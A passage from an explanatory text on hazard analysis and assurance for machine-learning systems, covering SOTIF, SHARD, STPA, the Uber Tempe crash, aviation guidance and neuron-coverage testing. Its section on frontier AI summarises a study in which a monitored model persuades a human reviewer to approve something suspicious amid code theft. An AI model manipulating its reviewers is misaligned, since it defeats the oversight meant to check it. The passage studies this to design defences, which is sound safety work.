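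In another group of scenarios, the command is correct but has no effect. For example, the braking software might command the brakes while another function sends them a conflicting command. These scenarios don't involve the network, so a team preoccupied with its accuracy could easily overlook them.

### Weaknesses without faults

Nothing was broken in the low-sun scenario, so it falls outside ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, a companion standard for road vehicles, covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns harm from functions that work as built but not well enough.

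The standard's term for such a weakness is a *functional insufficiency*. It can lie in the specification, if nobody required the car to brake for cyclists, or in the performance, if the network copes badly with silhouettes. A *triggering condition* is a condition in the surroundings that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The hazard arises only when both are present, such as low sun and a network that handles it badly, so an analyst has to look for the combination.

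Analysts sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. A person crossing at noon might be a known safe scenario. Low sun becomes a known hazardous scenario once the analysis identifies it, and developers can then improve the network, add a safeguard or keep the function switched off in strong glare. Other hazardous scenarios remain unknown, and developers must search for them through analysis, testing and driving until they can argue that what remains is acceptably small. Unknown safe scenarios do no harm, but they can make the search look more successful than it is.

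Opacity makes unknown hazardous scenarios harder to find, because engineers can only guess at a network's triggering conditions and test their guesses. They guess conditions that have names, such as glare, fog or a raincoat. Adversarial examples suggest that a network can also fail on pixel patterns that have no name, which experts cannot identify by discussion.

### Guide words for images, labels and boxes

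Chemical engineers use a more mechanical method to imagine hazards, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's design pipe by pipe and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow. A version for computer systems, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), applies five guide words to flows of information.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, adapted the five SHARD guidewords to a robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray. They applied the guidewords to a "robotic service", which may be sensing, deciding or moving, instead of a message between programs. "Omission" then includes a robot that fails to detect a user's request, and "value" includes misread sensor data as well as excessive force. They used SHARD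 for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for unsafe control actions arising from the user's interaction with the robot. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or someone misreading the state of the system, rather than from component failures. The robot was a research prototype, and nobody has yet compared the hazards the team foresaw with experience in a clinic.

The same guide words can be applied to the camera car's network and to the images that shaped it:

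| Guide word | The network's output | The training data |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No box around a person who is there | No images of people lying in the road |
| Commission | A box around a shadow | A label that marks a person on a poster as a pedestrian |
| Early | A report based on one blurred image, before a second can confirm it | Images from before the car got a new camera |
| Late | A box that arrives when the car can no longer stop | Images of a new kind of scooter that arrive after the final training |
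| Value | A box in the wrong place | Labels that cut off people's feet, so that the software misjudges their distance |

People can check the images for the flaws in the right-hand column, but only a test will show how such a flaw affects the car's behaviour. For example, a mislabelled poster may have no effect, or it may train the network to brake at bus stops.

An analyst can adapt FMEA by treating the steps of making the network as the parts. The analyst lists collection, labelling, division into training and test sets, training, and conversion for the car's chip, and asks how each could go wrong. For example, if the developers divide the images at random, two images taken a tenth of a second apart can end up in different sets. The network is then tested on scenes almost identical to ones it was trained on, so its score is too high. Applying a guide word to the network's output would not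 reveal this, because the output is the same whether or not the score is inflated. STPA would reveal it only if the analyst included the developers in the control structure and questioned the feedback they receive.

Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assign FMEA to failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA to situations that are unsafe even though nothing is unreliable. They assign fault trees, HAZOP and STPA to the overlap, where failures cause danger. This division is too neat, since an FMEA of the brakes will find dangerous failures, but it explains why a team that only lists failures would never find the Mars Polar Lander's early start.

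### What the investigators found in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out what the system recorded:

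| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
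| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A component analysis would have found how this began. Mistaking a pedestrian for something else is the most obvious failure mode of perception software, and it contributed here. The system could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in her case.

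The misclassification was so harmful because a rule elsewhere in the software discarded the record of an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. Each change therefore made the system treat a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The radar had detected her from about 107 metres away. The calculated stopping distance at the car's speed, within the braking limits that Uber had set, was roughly 40 metres. The car was still almost 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. A system that detected only that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane could have stopped in time.

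The system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms and violent manoeuvres. The system used the second to verify the hazard and look for another path, and it relied on the operator to take over but gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay it still did not brake hard, because its design reserved hard braking for collisions it could avoid completely. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

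According to the NTSB, the driving system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Uber's system turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. The two companies regarded the systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

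That left the operator, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two operators to one. It could check afterwards how attentive its operators had been, but rarely did. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

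Nearly all of this fits the headings of STPA. The discarded history gave the controller a false process model, the one-second delay was a flaw in its algorithm, and the operator and her managers lacked feedback. An analysis limited to broken parts would have missed most of it. This is good evidence that the important causes lay in the design and the organisation, but weaker evidence that STPA would have found them beforehand, because the investigators already knew the outcome. An analyst in 2017 would have had to pick the rule about discarded history out of a large design. A HAZOP team that asked what happens if the predicted path is wrong might have found it just as well.

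### General-purpose AI

Braking is a single command with an obvious purpose, whereas a general-purpose language model may write code one minute and search the web the next. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to such a model. The leading AI companies publish frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. These frameworks mention expert workshops and internal discussions, but Mylius found that they describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

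Mylius used a published scenario in which an AI company uses a capable model for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the model. Other programs and human reviewers check the model's work. He listed six losses and chose one, the theft of the company's code and research. He then drew the control structure, treating staff, software and models as controllers, and applied the four types of unsafe control action to each command. He developed four of the resulting unsafe control actions into loss scenarios to show the range of causes the method can identify.

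In one scenario, the responsible team detects a leak but delays the shutdown because it is under commercial pressure to finish important work. In another, a bug leaves part of the model's memory in place after a reset, and no one has arranged to check that the reset worked. In the third, the model persuades a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. Mylius could write these scenarios without knowing how the model represents anything internally, and only one of the three depends on what the model does.

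Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the scenario came from a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and a second look by any method would probably have added something. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with the developers' help. As evidence that the effort is manageable, he cites a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, by Google's account, would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if discovered early. John Thomas co-wrote both that account and the STPA handbook.

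### Language models as analysts

STPA is laborious because an analyst has to check every command against the four types of unsafe control action and trace each unsafe action back to its possible causes. Several research groups have therefore used language models to do this work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) object that such tools are themselves relevant to safety. A model may cite a standard that doesn't exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

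One tool divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure in free text. The software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a written reason.

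The team also ran STPA on the tool itself, with the language model and the engineer among the controllers, and derived eight rules for operating it, such as logging every call. Another 21 rules govern what the model writes. In one experiment, two strong models analysed the tool's design and arrived at 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight operating rules, while two weaker models reached 12 writing rules and three operating rules. A second experiment tested the model on 20 adversarial prompts that the team had not used to write the rules. Adding the writing rules to the model's instructions raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

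These results measure how well the tool follows good practice, but give little evidence of how many real hazards it overlooks. The rule-recovery figures come from a scanner that searches the text for fixed word patterns, so a model can score by using the right vocabulary. A second language model, used as a judge, agreed only modestly with the scanner (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tetteh and colleagues report that an early jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled conditions.

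The software creates the empty slots, so it doesn't skip rows as a tired engineer would. But it can only create slots for commands in the control structure, which the language model wrote in free text. If the model leaves out the developers who choose the training images, the tool will produce a full table that omits them.

### How complete is the list?

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This is reasonable for the types themselves, because a command is either absent or present, and if it is present, the fault must lie in giving it at all or in its content, timing or duration. The claim doesn't extend to the contexts in which each type is dangerous. If ten yes-or-no conditions describe a road scene, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ contexts, and the four types make 4,096 questions about a single command. An analyst who answered them all would still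 miss the low sun if it wasn't among the ten conditions.

It does not extend to loss scenarios either. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets goals for a more formal way of writing them, including helping beginners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook seven years earlier, still saw room for improvement in this step.

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every scenario that traditional methods had found and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily more complete, because the extra entries may be trivial or duplicates.

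A blind test is more convincing. Analysts study a system that has had an accident, without being told about it, and the organisers check whether they identified its cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes such a test for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which compared several methods on a reactor's high-pressure coolant injection. Leveson and Thomas report that in some cases where analysts did not know of an accident, only STPA identified its cause. Such a test shows that a method can find a serious scenario that others miss, but one accident is not enough to measure what share of all scenarios the method finds.

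Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and software inspectors have borrowed their solution. Suppose that two teams analyse the camera car separately. One finds 40 scenarios, the other 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, so it has presumably found about half of all there are, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100.$$

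Together the teams have found 70 hazards, so about 30 remain. The figures are invented, and the estimate assumes that the teams work independently. Two teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The problem would be worse with two copies of one language model. Still, with an overlap this small, a manager could not call either list complete.

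The other half of the objection is that STPA gives no likelihoods. Its defenders regard this as a strength. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are sparse and an event has no precedent.

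This defence works better for a new kind of AI system than for the camera car. People cross roads in low sun every day and rarely in carnival costume, but an analyst who ranks scenarios only by potential harm must rank the two equally, because the car could kill the pedestrian in either case. The developers can calculate when the sun is low on a given road and count the people who cross it at those hours. They have to test the network to learn how often it misses pedestrians in that light.

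## Writing requirements for the model and its data

Before the developers test how often the network misses people in low sun, they have to decide how many misses they can accept and in which conditions. The hazard analysis gave them the constraint that the car must stay at least its stopping distance from any person in its path. The network can't meet this constraint alone, because it controls neither the speed nor the brakes. Engineers have to work out what the network must contribute and write it as a requirement that a test can clearly pass or fail. Agogino and colleagues describe a learned component in an aircraft whose requirements also come first from the system around it. Its developers then add others for the operating conditions, the data and the training.

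### The operational design domain

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers design a system. The camera car's ODD might be paved public roads, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and rain but not snow. Agogino and colleagues also use the term for the inputs the model has to handle. The model's ODD needs more detail, such as the height of the sun, the dirt on the lens and the size of a person in pixels. Engineers give each parameter a range of permitted values, and reviewers look for missing parameters and wrong limits.

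If the network can't cope with low sun, the developers may remove low sun from the ODD. Agogino and colleagues point out that such a change can affect the requirements and safety assessment of the whole system. The car will still encounter low sun, so it must recognise glare and switch the function off, which means the function provides no protection in those conditions.

A list of ranges also leaves out how often each condition occurs. Suppose the network misses 0.02% of pedestrians by day and 1% at dusk (illustrative figures). If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.069%. If 20% do, it is 0.216%, about three times as high, although the same ODD covers both cases. Agogino and colleagues treat every input that fits the ODD as belonging to the distribution the model learned from, because developers are supposed to sample their data from the ODD. This assumption holds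 only if the ODD specifies frequencies as well as limits.

### Requirements without a full definition

Some learned functions have a complete specification. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones and a test case in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year research project for EASA. Its network has to reproduce a set of lookup tables, so the developers know the right output for every entry.

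Nobody has such a table for pedestrians, but engineers can write a *partial specification*, a set of statements that any acceptable network must satisfy. For example, if the network detects a person in an image, it must also detect that person in the mirror image. A person must not vanish between two images a tenth of a second apart unless something hides them. A box floating in the sky can't be a person in the car's path. Each statement rules out some wrong answers, but a network that never detected anyone would satisfy all of them.

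The people who label the images need a fuller definition of "pedestrian". They have to know whether to mark a person on a poster, a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a child on someone's shoulders. The written guide that answers these questions is the closest thing the project has to a specification of the term. An assessor can check the guide for omissions far more easily than the images.

### From a tolerable rate to a target

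Suppose that an encounter that calls for automatic braking occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that society will tolerate one missed braking in 10 million hours. Both figures are illustrative. The *miss probability per encounter* is the chance that the network fails to detect the pedestrian in time during one such encounter, and it may be at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{10^{-4}\ \text{encounters per hour}} = 10^{-3}.$$

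The network is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. This limit is much less strict than the rate per hour, because most hours contain no encounter. The limit tightens where encounters are more frequent. In a city centre where such encounters occur once in 1,000 hours, the same tolerable rate allows only one miss in 10,000. The calculation also assigns the whole tolerable rate to the network. If brake and camera failures use up half of it, the original limit of one in 1,000 falls to one in 2,000.

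"In time" also needs to be defined with a number. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier example needs 13.8 metres to brake and travels another 6.9 metres while the software waits for confirmation, for a total of 20.7 metres. The requirement could read: *within the ODD, the network reports a person in the car's path before the distance falls below 20.7 metres, with a probability of at least 0.999 per encounter.* A test can determine whether the network meets this requirement, but it takes thousands of encounters.

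The developers need a separate limit for false alarms. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 360 million in 10,000 hours. If the developers accept one needless emergency stop in that time, and a single false box could trigger the brakes, the network could make that mistake in only one image in 360 million. No detector is likely to be that good, so the software waits for more images, and the car travels 6.9 metres during the wait. Lowering the score threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a requirement that limits only one of these errors is easy to meet by allowing more of the other.

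### Why accuracy per image misleads

Developers usually score a detector image by image. Suppose that the network finds 90% of the pedestrians in single images. A person normally comes into view at least a second before the 20.7-metre limit, so the network gets ten images in which to find them. Assume for simplicity that one detection is enough. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be

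$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10},$$

ten million times better than the target.

Now suppose that the network misses 0.5% of pedestrians in every image, perhaps people in dark coats against a dark hedge, and misses everyone else in about 9.5% of images at random. The score per image is still 90%, because

$$0.005 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 0.0955 \approx 0.1.$$

The miss probability per encounter is now 0.005, five times the limit. Two networks with the same score can therefore differ by a factor of 50 million in this probability, which is what matters for safety.

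Ten images taken within a second are not independent because they show the same coat, hedge and light, just as the two pumps shared the same dirty water. The developers therefore have to state the requirement per encounter and count their test data the same way, so that 100,000 images from 500 encounters count as 500 cases.

Even a rate per encounter is an average. If children at dusk make up 1% of encounters and the network misses 5% of them, those misses use up half the allowance of one miss per thousand encounters. The network can still meet its target, so the developers may want a separate limit on the miss rate for each group. The MLEAP Consortium raises the same problem in its test case on finding damage to aircraft, where the goal was 95% accuracy, and argues that developers must also look at how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

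### Changes that must not matter

A *robustness* requirement limits how far the output may change when the input changes, but definitions of robustness vary. According to the MLEAP Consortium, EASA uses "stability" for ordinary variation in the input and "robustness" for adverse conditions, while the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both. Agogino and colleagues propose calling a model robust if it keeps its intended behaviour under a bounded change to its input.

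To make this testable, the developers have to specify the change and its size. For the camera car, they might require that a detected person stays detected when the image becomes up to 20% darker, or when raindrops cover up to 2% of it. They also have to state where the requirement applies. Agogino and colleagues exclude the inputs at which the right answer changes. If a person gradually disappears behind a van, the network must at some point stop reporting them, and just before that point a tiny change may alter the result.

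### What to ask of the data

Agogino and colleagues list relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance among the properties developers should check in their data. For the camera car, *relevance* means that the images are taken in the conditions of the ODD, with the camera the car will carry. *Completeness* means that the images cover the whole ODD, including low sun, which was missing from the first training set.

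*Accuracy* mainly concerns the labels, which must be very accurate to test the network against the target. If labellers overlook 0.5% of the pedestrians in the test images, that error is five times the miss rate the test is supposed to detect. The overlooked people are also likely to be the dark shapes that the network misses, and those misses are not counted because the people are not labelled.

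*Balance* is harder to define, because training and testing need different mixtures. If only 5% of the training images show dusk, the network may learn it poorly, so developers often add more. But Pham (2025), the chief adviser on machine learning at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that how data are distributed over the ODD shifts the model. Extra dusk images could make the network report more false pedestrians in ordinary shadows. The test set has to contain each condition in the proportion found on the road, or the developers have to measure the miss rate in each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs.

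Developers should split the data by journey rather than at random, so that nearly identical scenes do not end up in both the training and test sets.

### Arguing that the data cover the domain

To make completeness checkable, the developers can divide each ODD parameter into ranges and require the data to include encounters in every range, and in the combinations of ranges that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous, such as low sun on a wet road. They can't require every combination, because ten parameters with four ranges each give $4^{10}$, or just over a million, combinations. Many will never occur, and nobody can collect data for all the rest. An assessor can check the data against these specific requirements, but they cover only the parameters that someone thought of.

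New journeys provide a partial check on the list. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate how often something of an unseen kind will turn up. One divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose that reviewers sort 5,000 encounters into kinds and find 50 kinds that occurred only once. Then about

$$\frac{50}{5{,}000} = 1\%$$

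of future encounters will be of a kind that the data don't contain. The network may handle many of them well, but if it missed more than one in ten, they alone would use up the allowance of one in a thousand. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort, and it assumes that the future resembles the journeys so far.

Aviation has no standard way to determine that a training set is correct and complete either. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, raised the question in an early project. The MLEAP Consortium later drew on more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It then tested a selection of methods on tables, images and speech. None of them isolated even some of the factors, mostly because they were designed for other purposes, and the results for speech were no help. The consortium still found the methods useful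 for organising an expert's judgement. It recommends setting the data requirements from the ODD beforehand and then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

That second step is sensible, but it can't reveal a condition missing from both the training and test data, as low sun was.

### What theory promises about unseen images

Agogino and colleagues define *generalisability* as a model's ability to perform as required on inputs from its ODD that were not used during development. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the model's error on those inputs in use and its error on the training data. Developers cannot measure the error in use directly, so they normally substitute the error on the test set.

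A *generalisation bound* is a theorem that limits the gap. In one of the simplest, $N$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and $n$ is the number of independent training examples. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The more networks the algorithm can choose from, the more likely one is to fit the training examples by luck, so a larger $N$ loosens the bound. A small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has $N = 2^{8{,}000}$. With a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.053, so the true error is at most 5.3 percentage points above the training error. This is informative but far too loose for a target of 0.1%. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, the term is 3.3. The upper bound on the error rate is then above 300%,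 which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Mathematicians have found much sharper bounds, but when the MLEAP consortium applied selected bounds to its aviation cases, the results were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse network.

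This is awkward for applicants, because Bezzecchi and colleagues report that one of EASA's objectives calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. The consortium suggests supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one with a chosen frequency. A separate test set also avoids most of the problem, because the network is already fixed when the test begins, so $N$ is 1 and the network's size no longer matters. But both approaches assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the conditions on the road, so data collected only on summer days can't support a guarantee for driving at night or in winter.

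### Learning assurance and the W-shaped lifecycle

EASA has built its aviation guidance for such models around *learning assurance*. The definition quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues covers the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust enough. The idea came from a joint study by EASA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean, which Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* described as the first proposed guidelines of their kind.

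Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts, each checked against the requirement at the same level. Training adds another V, which makes a W. In the version that a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing, developers use the first V to define the model and its data, train the model and verify the result. In the second V, they implement the trained model on the aircraft's hardware and test the finished system.

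The test at the middle peak of the W lets developers distinguish two kinds of error that a single test at the end would not separate. If the trained network misses too many people on the laboratory computer, the cause lies in the data or the training. If it passes there but fails on the car's chip, something went wrong in the conversion.

The guidance is unfinished. EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the committee's draft standard, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development. The draft covers only models that do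 not learn in use, and only up to design assurance level C, which excludes levels A and B, where a failure could kill people.

### Tracing a model to its data

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from raw data through preparation and training to the version in service. For the camera car, an assessor could start from the requirement about low sun, find the parameter "height of the sun" in the ODD, and trace it to the 800 encounters collected for it, the training run that used them, and the resulting network's miss rate in low sun.

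This restores some of the benefits of traceability in conventional software. The assessor can see that someone dealt with each requirement and that the tested network is the one in the car. If a batch of labels turns out to be wrong, the developers can identify every version of the network trained on it.

However, the chain has a gap at the training run. The committee acknowledges in its presentation that the low-level design developed by the machine isn't directly traceable to functional needs. An engineer can show that the network was trained on the 800 encounters, but not whether it learned to recognise people in glare or merely the streets where the developers filmed them. The engineer can't use the records to trace backward from the weights either.

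The records let engineers identify possible causes of an anomaly, such as a mislabelled batch. To confirm that a batch was the cause, the developers would have to retrain the model without it, and retraining may change much else. Bezzecchi and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that the records let engineers identify the root causes of anomalies.

### Six characteristics of a trained model

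The FAA would rather judge the finished model than the process that produced it. Pham argues that engineers should verify an item's requirements independently of how its developer chose to build it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on process, and that it has described six characteristics to industry in technical meetings. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and to show that the deployed system meets them. The requirements in the last column are illustrative:

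| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for the camera car |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | The network's box overlaps the labelled box by at least 70% |
| Behaviour | The output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | A box around every person in the ODD; no boxes that trigger braking when snow covers the lens |
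| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | At most one miss in 1,000 encounters |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | About 90% of boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a person |
| Sensitivity | The change in the output when the input changes slightly | Darkening the image by 10% moves a box by no more than 5 pixels |
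| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid input values by the modelling data | At least 200 encounters for every 5 degrees of sun height |

Some of the terms are ambiguous. In machine learning, "precision" usually means the share of reported pedestrians who are real, which is a different quantity. "Level of confidence" could refer to a single box, as in the table, or to the statistical certainty of the measured miss rate. An applicant would have to settle these meanings with the FAA before testing begins.

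The list suits an opaque model because testers can measure the first five characteristics without understanding the model's weights. But these measurements depend on data completeness, which is a property of the dataset. If the team collected its test images only in summer, the expected error will look low even if the testers calculate it carefully. Before trusting the measurements, an assessor must therefore also examine how the team gathered, labelled and divided the images, which is the process evidence that the European approach requires.

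## Choosing tests systematically

The requirement for the camera car allows at most one miss in 1,000 encounters, and testers have to choose which encounters to check it with. If they just drive around and record, most of the people they film will be crossing the road in good light, and the testers will be slow to find the network's failures. Testers of conventional software can look for code that no test has reached, but processing a single image runs all of a network's code, so testers of networks need another way to identify what is still untested.

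Researchers have tried to choose tests systematically by using the network's internal activity, the list of operating conditions, known relations between images, and searches that use each result to pick the next test. All four approaches select tests in order to find failures, so the share of failures among those tests does not estimate how often the network fails on the road.

### Counting active neurons

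In this research, a network's nodes are usually called *neurons*. A neuron is active for an input if its output exceeds some threshold $t$. The *neuron coverage* of a test set $T$ is the share of all neurons $N$ that at least one test activates:

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. Take a network with four neurons and three test images (the outputs are invented):

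| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Empty road | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Child at dusk | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first image activates neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The other two images add nothing. With a threshold of 0.3, the image of the child at dusk also activates neuron 2, and coverage rises to 75%. If the network misses the child, a tester who uses the 0.5 threshold and keeps only images that raise coverage would throw away the image that reveals the failure.

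Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* because code coverage was so uninformative. They ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. Code coverage was 100% every time, while neuron coverage never exceeded 34% at a threshold of 0.75.

Their tool also generates new tests. It starts from an input on which several networks agree and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect their outputs. It then alters the image step by step to make one network's output differ from the others' and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. Rules keep the image plausible, for example by allowing only changes in brightness or small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into the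 guard rail, on a slightly darker version. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, the tool produced between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed.

The disagreements were real, but the coverage goal did little to produce them. In three experiments on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal lowered the number of disagreements, in one case from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues still saw a benefit because the generated images became more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the original image, and that difference also grows when images are just more distorted.

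### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, so the four-neuron network has 40 targets if $k$ is 10. Another counts the neurons whose outputs the tests push outside that range. *TensorFuzz* (2018) mentions a family of measures inspired by MC/DC. *Surprise coverage* compares the pattern of activity for a new image with the patterns for the training images, on the theory that a good test differs from the training images, but not too much.

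*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the original measure on eight networks: four that read digits, two that recognised objects and two that steered cars. The researchers modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples so that they also raised neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets. For each combination of network, method and one of four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

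Part of this result comes from the experiment's design, because the coverage goal competes with the attack for the same small change to the image. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage goal to 35% at its strongest setting. But if coverage indicated good tests, raising it should not have interfered with finding failures so often. The experiment also showed how arbitrary the coverage percentage is. For the unaltered images, it averaged 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75. In one set of digits, raising coverage by about 40% made the network answer "8" for 45% of the images, apparently because eights normally activate more neurons.

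In conventional software, higher coverage helps because developers fix the bugs that the new tests reveal. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, looked for the same effect in eight networks. They repeatedly added 250 adversarial images to the training data, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network on each of the ten enlarged sets. Coverage rose, but resistance to attack did not rise steadily with it. All the correlations they plotted between a coverage measure and a robustness measure were between -0.4 and 0.4.

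Studies with other designs had similar results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one robustness score. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared subsets of test inputs using neuron coverage and six of its successors, and concluded that none was a good indicator of how many faults a subset finds.

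*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the tools' early successes to their search for adversarial examples. These lie almost everywhere in the space that the coverage measures divide up, while natural images are sparse in it, so the tools would probably have found failures without measuring coverage.

Some evidence does link coverage to finding faults. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests covering more of a network's critical pathways fail more often. It measured this only on synthetic inputs and for neurons already identified as suspect, so the result may help engineers locate a fault but is weak evidence about coverage in general. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a measure called NLC, based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together,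 and reported that it correlates strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults.

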